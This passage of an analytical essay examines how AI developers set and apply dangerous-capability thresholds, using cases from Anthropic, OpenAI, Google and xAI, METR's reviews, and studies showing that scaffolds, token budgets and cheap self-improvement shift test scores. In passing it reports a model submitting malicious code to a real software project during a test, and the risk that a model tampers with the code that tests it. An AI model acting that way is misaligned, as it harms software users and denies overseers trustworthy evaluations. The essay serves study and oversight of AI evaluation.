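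Employees have some power to object. At least 200 of them must see the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, which matters because that officer also interprets the policy and approves releases. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust demands one, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Even a CB-2 verdict would not trigger a review on its own. A third party checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right.

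At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership makes the final decision (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025), and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At Google DeepMind, the company's own governance bodies decide, and Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

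### Should the threshold be a number?

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35% of the maximum, and every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

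The assessors graded documents, so a low score shows that a company hasn't stated a tolerance, not that it has taken too much risk. Their method also assumes that practices from older industries suit AI. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the new version still has no figure for acceptable risk.

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for such figures in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold might say that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it directly sets how much risk is too much. But they think nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, so they advise companies to set a risk threshold, use it to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and rely mainly on capability tests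 for actual decisions. They think regulators have the best claim to set the figure in the long run.

The estimate can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a company will accept at most 0.001 additional biological attacks a year, or one in a thousand years. It estimates that 200 people a year would attempt an attack, and that the model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. That gives 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.002 additional attacks a year, which is twice the limit. If an analyst instead enters 50 people, a figure hardly anyone could prove wrong, the result is 0.0005 and the model passes.

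An expert survey that Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025 warned that companies may underestimate a risk to stay below a threshold. A warning from experts can't show how often this happens. A threshold described in words leaves room for the same thing, since a company can decide that a model's weaknesses keep it below the threshold. With a numerical threshold, the analyst at least has to write down the 50, and an outsider can ask where it came from.

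Anthropic's policy used to contain more numbers. The 2023 version set aside 1% of computing power for getting the best performance out of a model in tests, and required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company dropped both in October 2024, saying that such methods go out of date and that the science couldn't support a precise margin. That argument is reasonable, but the change made it harder for outsiders to show that the company had broken a rule.

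In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West make the closest published argument to a charge that developers bend their thresholds. They point out that societies settled on acceptable risks for nuclear and defence systems decades ago but have never done so for AI. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have made that decision themselves, replacing established safety methods with vague ones and using talk of an arms race to justify taking more risk. They call this "safety revisionism" and expect it to lead to a race to the bottom, particularly in military uses of AI.

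They mainly object to how high the limits are and who sets them, and they don't show that anyone lowered an estimate to meet a limit. Anthropic's argument about competitors and OpenAI's option to relax its requirements do fit their description. Anthropic could reply that a developer which stops alone gives up its influence and makes nobody safer. That may be true of any one company, but if every company acts on this reasoning, none will stop.

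### When a developer can't rule a capability out

As a precaution, developers have sometimes treated a model as having a dangerous capability when they couldn't rule it out. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed what was then its lower biological threshold. OpenAI did the same for Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

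The rule changes which tests a developer should want. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, a weak test would reveal the ability half the time, and a thorough test 95% of the time. Neither test gives false alarms.

If safeguards apply only when a test reveals the ability, a developer that wants to avoid them has reason to choose the weak test, which the model passes 85% of the time, compared with about 72% for the thorough one. If the developer must instead show that the chance of the ability is below 5%, the model can never pass using the weak test, because the chance is still about 18% after a clean result. The developer then needs the thorough test, where a clean result leaves the chance at about 2%.

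This only works if someone sets the 5%. In practice, the developer decides when it has ruled something out, and that judgment can change over time. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Its 2024 policy required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Under version 3.4, the company commits to discussing whether it believes it has crossed one.

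A strict version of the rule would probably have put Mythos 5 above CB-2, since Anthropic described its decision as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Precaution is also easier when the required safeguards already exist. A company that has built good biological filters loses little by assuming that its next model crosses the threshold, but it could lose a great deal if that assumption meant halting development.

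### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk meets that standard. They must use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable.

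California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, explain the thresholds in it and follow it. They must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but they don't have to use any. The law defines a catastrophe partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, is due to take effect in January 2027.

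OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the European and Californian rules. It has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The developer still sets the thresholds under both sets of rules.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company could be fined for publishing an estimate it knew was too low. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so it wouldn't cover the motivated reasoning that Kunda described.

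### The two gates side by side

| Part of the gate | American air strikes | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What people estimate | Civilian casualties from one attack | What a model can do, and the risk that follows |
| Who sets the limit | President, defense secretary or regional commander | The developer |
| Form of the limit | A number, at least until 2018 | Usually a description |
| Who makes the estimate | Certified military analysts | The developer's staff, with some outside testers |
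| How often they use the gate | Tens of thousands of strikes in a few years | A few releases a year for each developer |
| What happens above the limit | A more senior person decides | The developer adds safeguards or stops |
| Whether anyone sees the outcome | Sometimes, with poor counts | Some attempts at misuse |
| Higher authority | Up to the president | The company's board |

There are too few releases to look for bunching. Anthropic released at least seven new models or pairs of models in 2026, and each received a verdict in words. Even if all of them had been borderline cases decided in the company's favor, nobody could plot a distribution from them.

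Outcomes are also much less informative. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some biological cases. Only one case, of illicit copying, involved Fable or Mythos models. Such cases show what people attempt, but they can't confirm an estimate that a catastrophe is very unlikely, because a period without one is likely whether or not the estimate is right. If a model carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one.

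The comparison also fails in other ways. A strike is over in seconds, while a developer can add filters to a released model or withdraw it, provided nobody has stolen a copy. Military estimates cover harm that planners expect and the law may permit. No developer expects its model to cause a pandemic, so developers are estimating a small chance of an enormous harm, which is harder than estimating the number of people in a building.

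Outside checks have been limited. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2's AI research ability before its release, but not its ability in biology. Anthropic didn't pay for the evaluation, but it provided access and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR's earlier review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026) also dealt with AI research.

Referring a decision to someone more senior also has a different effect in an AI company than in the military. In the military, it usually moves the decision further from the people who want the strike, even if the general always approves it. An AI company's chief executive is responsible for revenue as well as safety, and may want to release a model more than the staff who tested it do.

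## What AI developers have done when a model neared a threshold

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, has said the old rules put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

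Karnofsky had a reason to emphasize the pressure, since he was explaining why the company had dropped the commitment that created it. Still, few people inside any of these institutions have described the temptation so directly. The main public evidence of what developers then did is their system cards, risk reports and the successive versions of their frameworks.

### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from February 2026 onwards. It made some of these revisions around the time of a decision that the old wording would have affected, although a revision can simply correct a mistake.

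Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the company's standard for protecting a model against theft. The standard no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can already reach the systems that hold the model. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need that standard. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, because it is much harder to guard a model against one's own engineers than against outside criminals. But a company also has a reason to narrow a requirement it can't meet in time, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the old one.

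In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements in response to a less careful rival. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if OpenAI itself judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. If several developers are allowed to loosen their rules when another does, the least careful one can end up setting the limit for all of them.

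Anthropic made the largest change to its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

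According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Gallagher points out that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The law didn't prevent the change. To comply with California's SB 53, Anthropic had published a separate, thinner document that defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

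The change came less than three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. In that model's system card, Anthropic had written that models in the near future could "with high probability" cross its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing unintended goals, and a level of security that was already in place, but it would not have forced a pause. The pledge would have mattered more at the next threshold up, for which the company had not yet specified its safeguards in detail.

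Both versions of the policy are public and the company named competition as a reason for the change, so this is a well-documented case of a developer loosening a limit. Loosening it might even lead staff to make more honest estimates. In the shading model, the analyst shades less when the benefit of passing is smaller, and staff who no longer expect a verdict to halt the company have less to gain from a convenient one. However, the estimate then has less influence on whether the company proceeds.

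Developers also change the limits within individual tests. In one trial, experts with PhDs used a model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of rising ability. For Opus 4.6 it lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to help people much more to cross it. Anthropic said that, after consulting experts, it thought the new figure better represented the obstacles in a real laboratory. The change didn't affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, but a later model whose users averaged three would pass under the new threshold and not the old one.

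Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August 2026 the company had redefined both of its main thresholds. Mowshowitz noted that the new definitions were more detailed than the simple statements they replaced. Added detail can make a rule easier to check, but it can also make a verdict harder to compare with the previous one.

### Deciding that the rule does not apply

Gallagher writes about the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. Three of the cases are disputes over whether a rule covered the model.

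In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High for cyberattacks. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but conceded on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to test for this ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

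Even if OpenAI read its own rule correctly, the exemption is weak because it allowed the company to leave out safeguards when it had no good test for the ability. A developer that must rule an ability out has a reason to build a good test for it.

On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all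 along. That is plausible but unproven, and the jump in the score would seem to count as material whichever model produced it.

The third developer, xAI, had set one of the few numerical limits in the industry. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that carries out tasks by itself.

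The company then released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, which is as hard to interpret as a casualty estimate of 29 under a limit of 30. Engineers may have trained the model to lie less and stopped when it passed, someone may have adjusted the way they ran the test, or the score may have been luck. If the test had 1,000 questions, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the distance to the limit. The usual check looks for results bunched just under the limit, so it can't be applied to a single score.

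### The survey behind Claude Opus 4.6

When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Its automated tests no longer helped, because the model had exceeded the cutoffs on most of them. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. The model achieved 427-fold with experimental tools and 190-fold with the standard ones. On a set of small research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability, and the model scored 0.61.

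Instead, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model, given better tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher in their own area within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with these, such as that the model couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported a final result of none out of 16. It had not decided beforehand how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold.

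METR had access to the questions and some non-public evidence. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey.

The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered every probability under 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model would meet the threshold, they would all have ticked "unlikely", and the survey would have been unanimous even though nobody had ruled the ability out.

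METR thought the survey's wording could also lead employees to understate what the model could do. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision on the threshold, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The follow-up is another case of one-sided rechecking, like the drone that analysts send only when an estimate is too high. Some of the other eleven people may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one, and checking with them would have taken eleven more messages. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason in them to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. It did learn that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen people under 50% and one without a direct answer.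 METR published two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct this in its own report.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

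The verdict had little practical effect, because the security standard was already in place and Anthropic chose to write the report on sabotage risks that crossing the threshold would have required. An assessor could not have avoided the extra work by finding that the model was below the threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz reacted to the use of a staff survey with "Yikes" but thought the release was correct. Mowshowitz worried more that the process was "breaking down" and might not produce the right answer for the next major model.

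### A speed-up just under two

Anthropic's present AI research threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress, measured against the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company expressed less certainty in its private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

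This resembles the successive drafts an auditor of casualty estimates would want to see. Here, the drafts show that the public received a firmer statement than the company's own analysis supported. They don't show anyone lowering the number, since the central estimate was under two in private as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

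METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and compared recent progress on an index of test scores with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
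|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

An analyst who wanted a particular answer could therefore find a defensible method that put the figure above or below two. Deciding how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI also takes judgment. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made the pace about 1.7 times the old one. But the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of the doubling.

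Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version. Anthropic had just told investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it judged that it had not yet met the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected strongly and, in a heading, accused the company of gaslighting its readers.

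With a range of 1.1 to 2.9, the true figure could be above or below two, so the decision depends on how the uncertainty is treated. Anthropic resolved it in its own favor, although it had chosen caution when it couldn't rule out a biological danger from Opus 4.

### The biology verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic also judged in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In the trial that Mowshowitz quotes, teams of experts used the model on two demanding tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

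Some of the results would worry a cautious reader. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in the same estimate for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished the first task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, the model made them about seven and a half times as fast by the graders' estimate.

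Other results were reassuring. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and computational analysis, but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had pushed the model past the threshold, but wanted to know what higher score would have done so. If nobody sets that score beforehand, a 4 out of 10 could still be judged too low, and so could a 5. Mowshowitz also doubted that these trials would reveal a sudden leap in ability before it happened.

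In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic warned that a biology test without a clear pass mark could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual change hides that an important threshold has been crossed. It therefore refused to treat the test as strong evidence that a model was safe.

Anthropic has now judged that five models fall short of the higher threshold: Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in September, and then Mythos 5.2. It reached the same verdict on Opus 5's research ability, and it made the Mythos 5.1 judgment "with some uncertainty". Each verdict may be correct, but comparing each model mainly with the one before it is a poor way to notice how far the whole series has advanced.

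### When developers assumed the worst

The same companies have also treated models as more dangerous than they could prove, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex reached its High level for cyberattacks, but treated the model as High because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI was less cautious about misalignment safeguards for the same model, where it resolved a doubt in its own favor.

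Anthropic has also raised some of its own risk ratings. In its August 2026 report, it raised the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also raised an earlier risk rating for known weapons after discovering that some of its filters had been off, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These changes suggest that Anthropic does not always adjust its estimates to look safe. However, neither change took a risk above "low", so neither put a release in doubt.

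The drawbacks of these precautions are difficult to quantify, but users do notice them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent people to a weaker model. Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, used the model to build a demonstration of DNA sequencing without trouble, but warned that anyone doing real biological work would probably run into its restrictions. Some biologists may switch to other providers, though neither writer estimates how many.

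The restrictions also benefit the developer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company's biology and cyber safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone. The developer accepts a real reduction in what the product can do and in return is permitted to proceed. The rule should work this way, and it gives the developer a reason to admit that a model is dangerous.

Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex both went on sale with new safeguards. These releases are good evidence that developers will accept a moderate burden, but they don't help much in predicting what developers would do if the safeguards didn't exist yet, a situation in which Anthropic's old policy would have required a pause.

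### Pressure on the people who assess

Assessors work to a release date. The Opus 4.6 system card says that staff "under time pressure" used the model itself to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic recognized that a model with harmful aims could use such work to tamper with its own tests. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it had seen no evidence that the model had such aims. But it warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

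A test's length can also affect its result. In the trial with the virus protocol, experts using Opus 4.6 had three days, while those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had four.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

The failures fall steadily as the time increases, so the table can't show which model helped most. Anthropic noted the difference in conditions, but still cited the finding that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor when explaining why the model hadn't crossed the higher biological threshold. Opus 4.6 might have seemed more helpful with a fourth day. But it would have had to cut the failures by almost three quarters to reach the mark of 1.8, so Anthropic would very probably have reached the same verdict. A shorter trial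 could change the verdict for a model closer to the limit, even if the organizers shortened it only to save time.

An assessor may also fear the consequences of speaking to outsiders. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. The company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about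 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Neither account includes a claim that anyone altered a test result. If the company's version is right, it was enforcing ordinary confidentiality rules. Either way, colleagues may become more careful about what they tell an evaluator, because they can't easily know which disclosures are safe.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The report is evidence that staff feel free to voice doubts, at least anonymously. The companies had not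 released these models, so the report doesn't show either company overriding an unfavorable estimate.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR has probably had more access to developers' internal evidence than any other private group. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR an unredacted risk report and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5's written reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment in early 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states where redactions affected its conclusions.

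The terms of three 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how access and publication can conflict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the terms of the second review, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) describes those of the third.

| METR's review | What it could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
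|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and AI research, May | The survey questions and other non-public evidence | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| Speed of AI research, November | Eleven weeks with internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

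In the first two reviews, the company could have stopped METR from publishing, and readers would not have learned of a suppressed review, except that METR could say the first was under way. By November, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the conclusions depended on it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a credible reason in this field. The new terms are a real improvement, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the argument.

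The engineers who did the backchecks in Gujarat took their own readings from the same chimneys. METR runs some of its own tests, but it had to rely mostly on the company's records to assess the speed of research. It took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to test Opus 4.6 for biological dangers, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model's alignment. The UK institute can publish unwelcome results, as it did in October 2026 when it described how Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of its tests.

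### Proof, suspicion and the number of decisions

Documents establish what the developers did in most of these cases. They rarely establish why.

| Case | Established | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | The company narrowed it eight days before it first applied | It couldn't have met the old one |
| Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | xAI released it with a score above its own limit | xAI invented the exemption to permit the release |
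| Grok 4.1 Thinking | It scored one point under the limit | Someone adjusted the test |
| Opus 4.6 survey, February 2026 | The company rechecked only the worrying answers | The recheck changed people's minds unfairly |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI left out safeguards that critics say the rule required | OpenAI knew that the rule applied |
| Deep Think, February 2026 | Google relied on evaluations of an earlier model | It was running a new one |
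| Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | The company removed it and cited competition | It expected to need the exemption soon |
| Speed of AI research, August 2026 | The public report left out a doubt in the private one | The company wanted to stay under two |
| Mythos 5.2 and biology, November 2026 | The published results came without a clear pass mark | A firm mark would have changed the verdict |

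None of these is a proven case of someone lowering an estimate to get a model released. The two strongest findings are that Anthropic changed its rules by dropping its pledge and that xAI set its own limit aside by exceeding it.

The nine cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because critics and journalists picked them for being contentious, and a rate would have to include the uncontentious decisions too. Anthropic made at least seven releases in 2026. If it judged each against its two main thresholds, it made about fourteen decisions. Including the other leading developers probably brings the total to a few dozen.

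Suppose an auditor with full access examined Anthropic's fourteen decisions and found that the company had distorted two of them. The estimated rate would be 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 43%. Finding none would be weak reassurance, because a company that distorted one decision in ten would still have about a 23% chance of distorting none in a set of fourteen.

Those figures assume that the decisions are independent, but largely the same people judge one model after another, using similar trials and the same reading of the threshold. If Anthropic's reading of CB-2 is too demanding, all five of its verdicts since June could be wrong for the same reason, and an auditor would learn little more from them than from a single verdict.

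## How far AI test results move with the evaluator's choices

There are too few release decisions to calculate a rate, so it helps to know how much evaluators can change a result. Researchers have measured this by testing the same model in different ways and comparing the scores.

### Tools, budget and training

A model under test usually works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and instructions. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested six models on office tasks in simulated workspaces. The models completed 0% to 8% of the tasks with a bare scaffold, and 39% to 63% when the scaffold included explicit guidance on tool use. With that guidance, the best five models scored within ten percentage points of each other, so the scaffold affected scores far more than the choice among those five.

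With the bare scaffold, the models' rate of unsafe actions was also only 0% to 4%. But many runs ended within three steps, and models that did find their tools readily took unsafe actions, so an assessor who looked only at the low rate could have wrongly called the models safe.

Evaluators also limit how many tokens, or fragments of words, a model may read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised this limit for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

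| Test | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
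| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics test had only twelve problems. In the last three tests, models got nearly all of the benefit with the usual budget, so a small budget doesn't always lower the results much.

Results also depended on the rules for submitting answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model keep trying raised its score by 9.3 points without feedback on whether its answers were right, and by 25.2 points with feedback. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether they got in, but less so for open-ended questions. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a model's best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. Counting the first or last answer instead lowered the results on most tests.

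The token budget makes a large difference in hacking tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the task length, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. If a capability threshold were set at one working day, the choice between these budgets would determine whether the models crossed it. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI has said the longest task in the set takes 12 hours.

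Cost is a weak reason to test with a small token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, which is very little for a leading developer.

An evaluator can also improve the model itself. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a small model that anyone can download. It solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles on a single attempt. The researchers then tried five improvements, with no help from people or stronger models:

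1. more attempts at each puzzle
2. more steps within each attempt
3. having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
4. training it on 33 of its own successful runs
5. having it redesign the scaffold

Less than $36 of computing raised the model's success rate by more than 40% relative to the starting point, which would put it above 80%. Rewriting the instructions helped most. The model is now old and the puzzles come from a contest for high school students, so the success rates are out of date. But the increase shows how much a cheap effort could add to a score that an evaluator might otherwise have reported as final.

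*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget improved results on hacking tasks but did not meaningfully improve them on defensive tasks, where an agent investigates an attack. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that how much the scaffold affected measured safety also varied widely from test to test. An evaluator therefore has to raise the budget and check whether the score changes to know whether the original budget was large enough.

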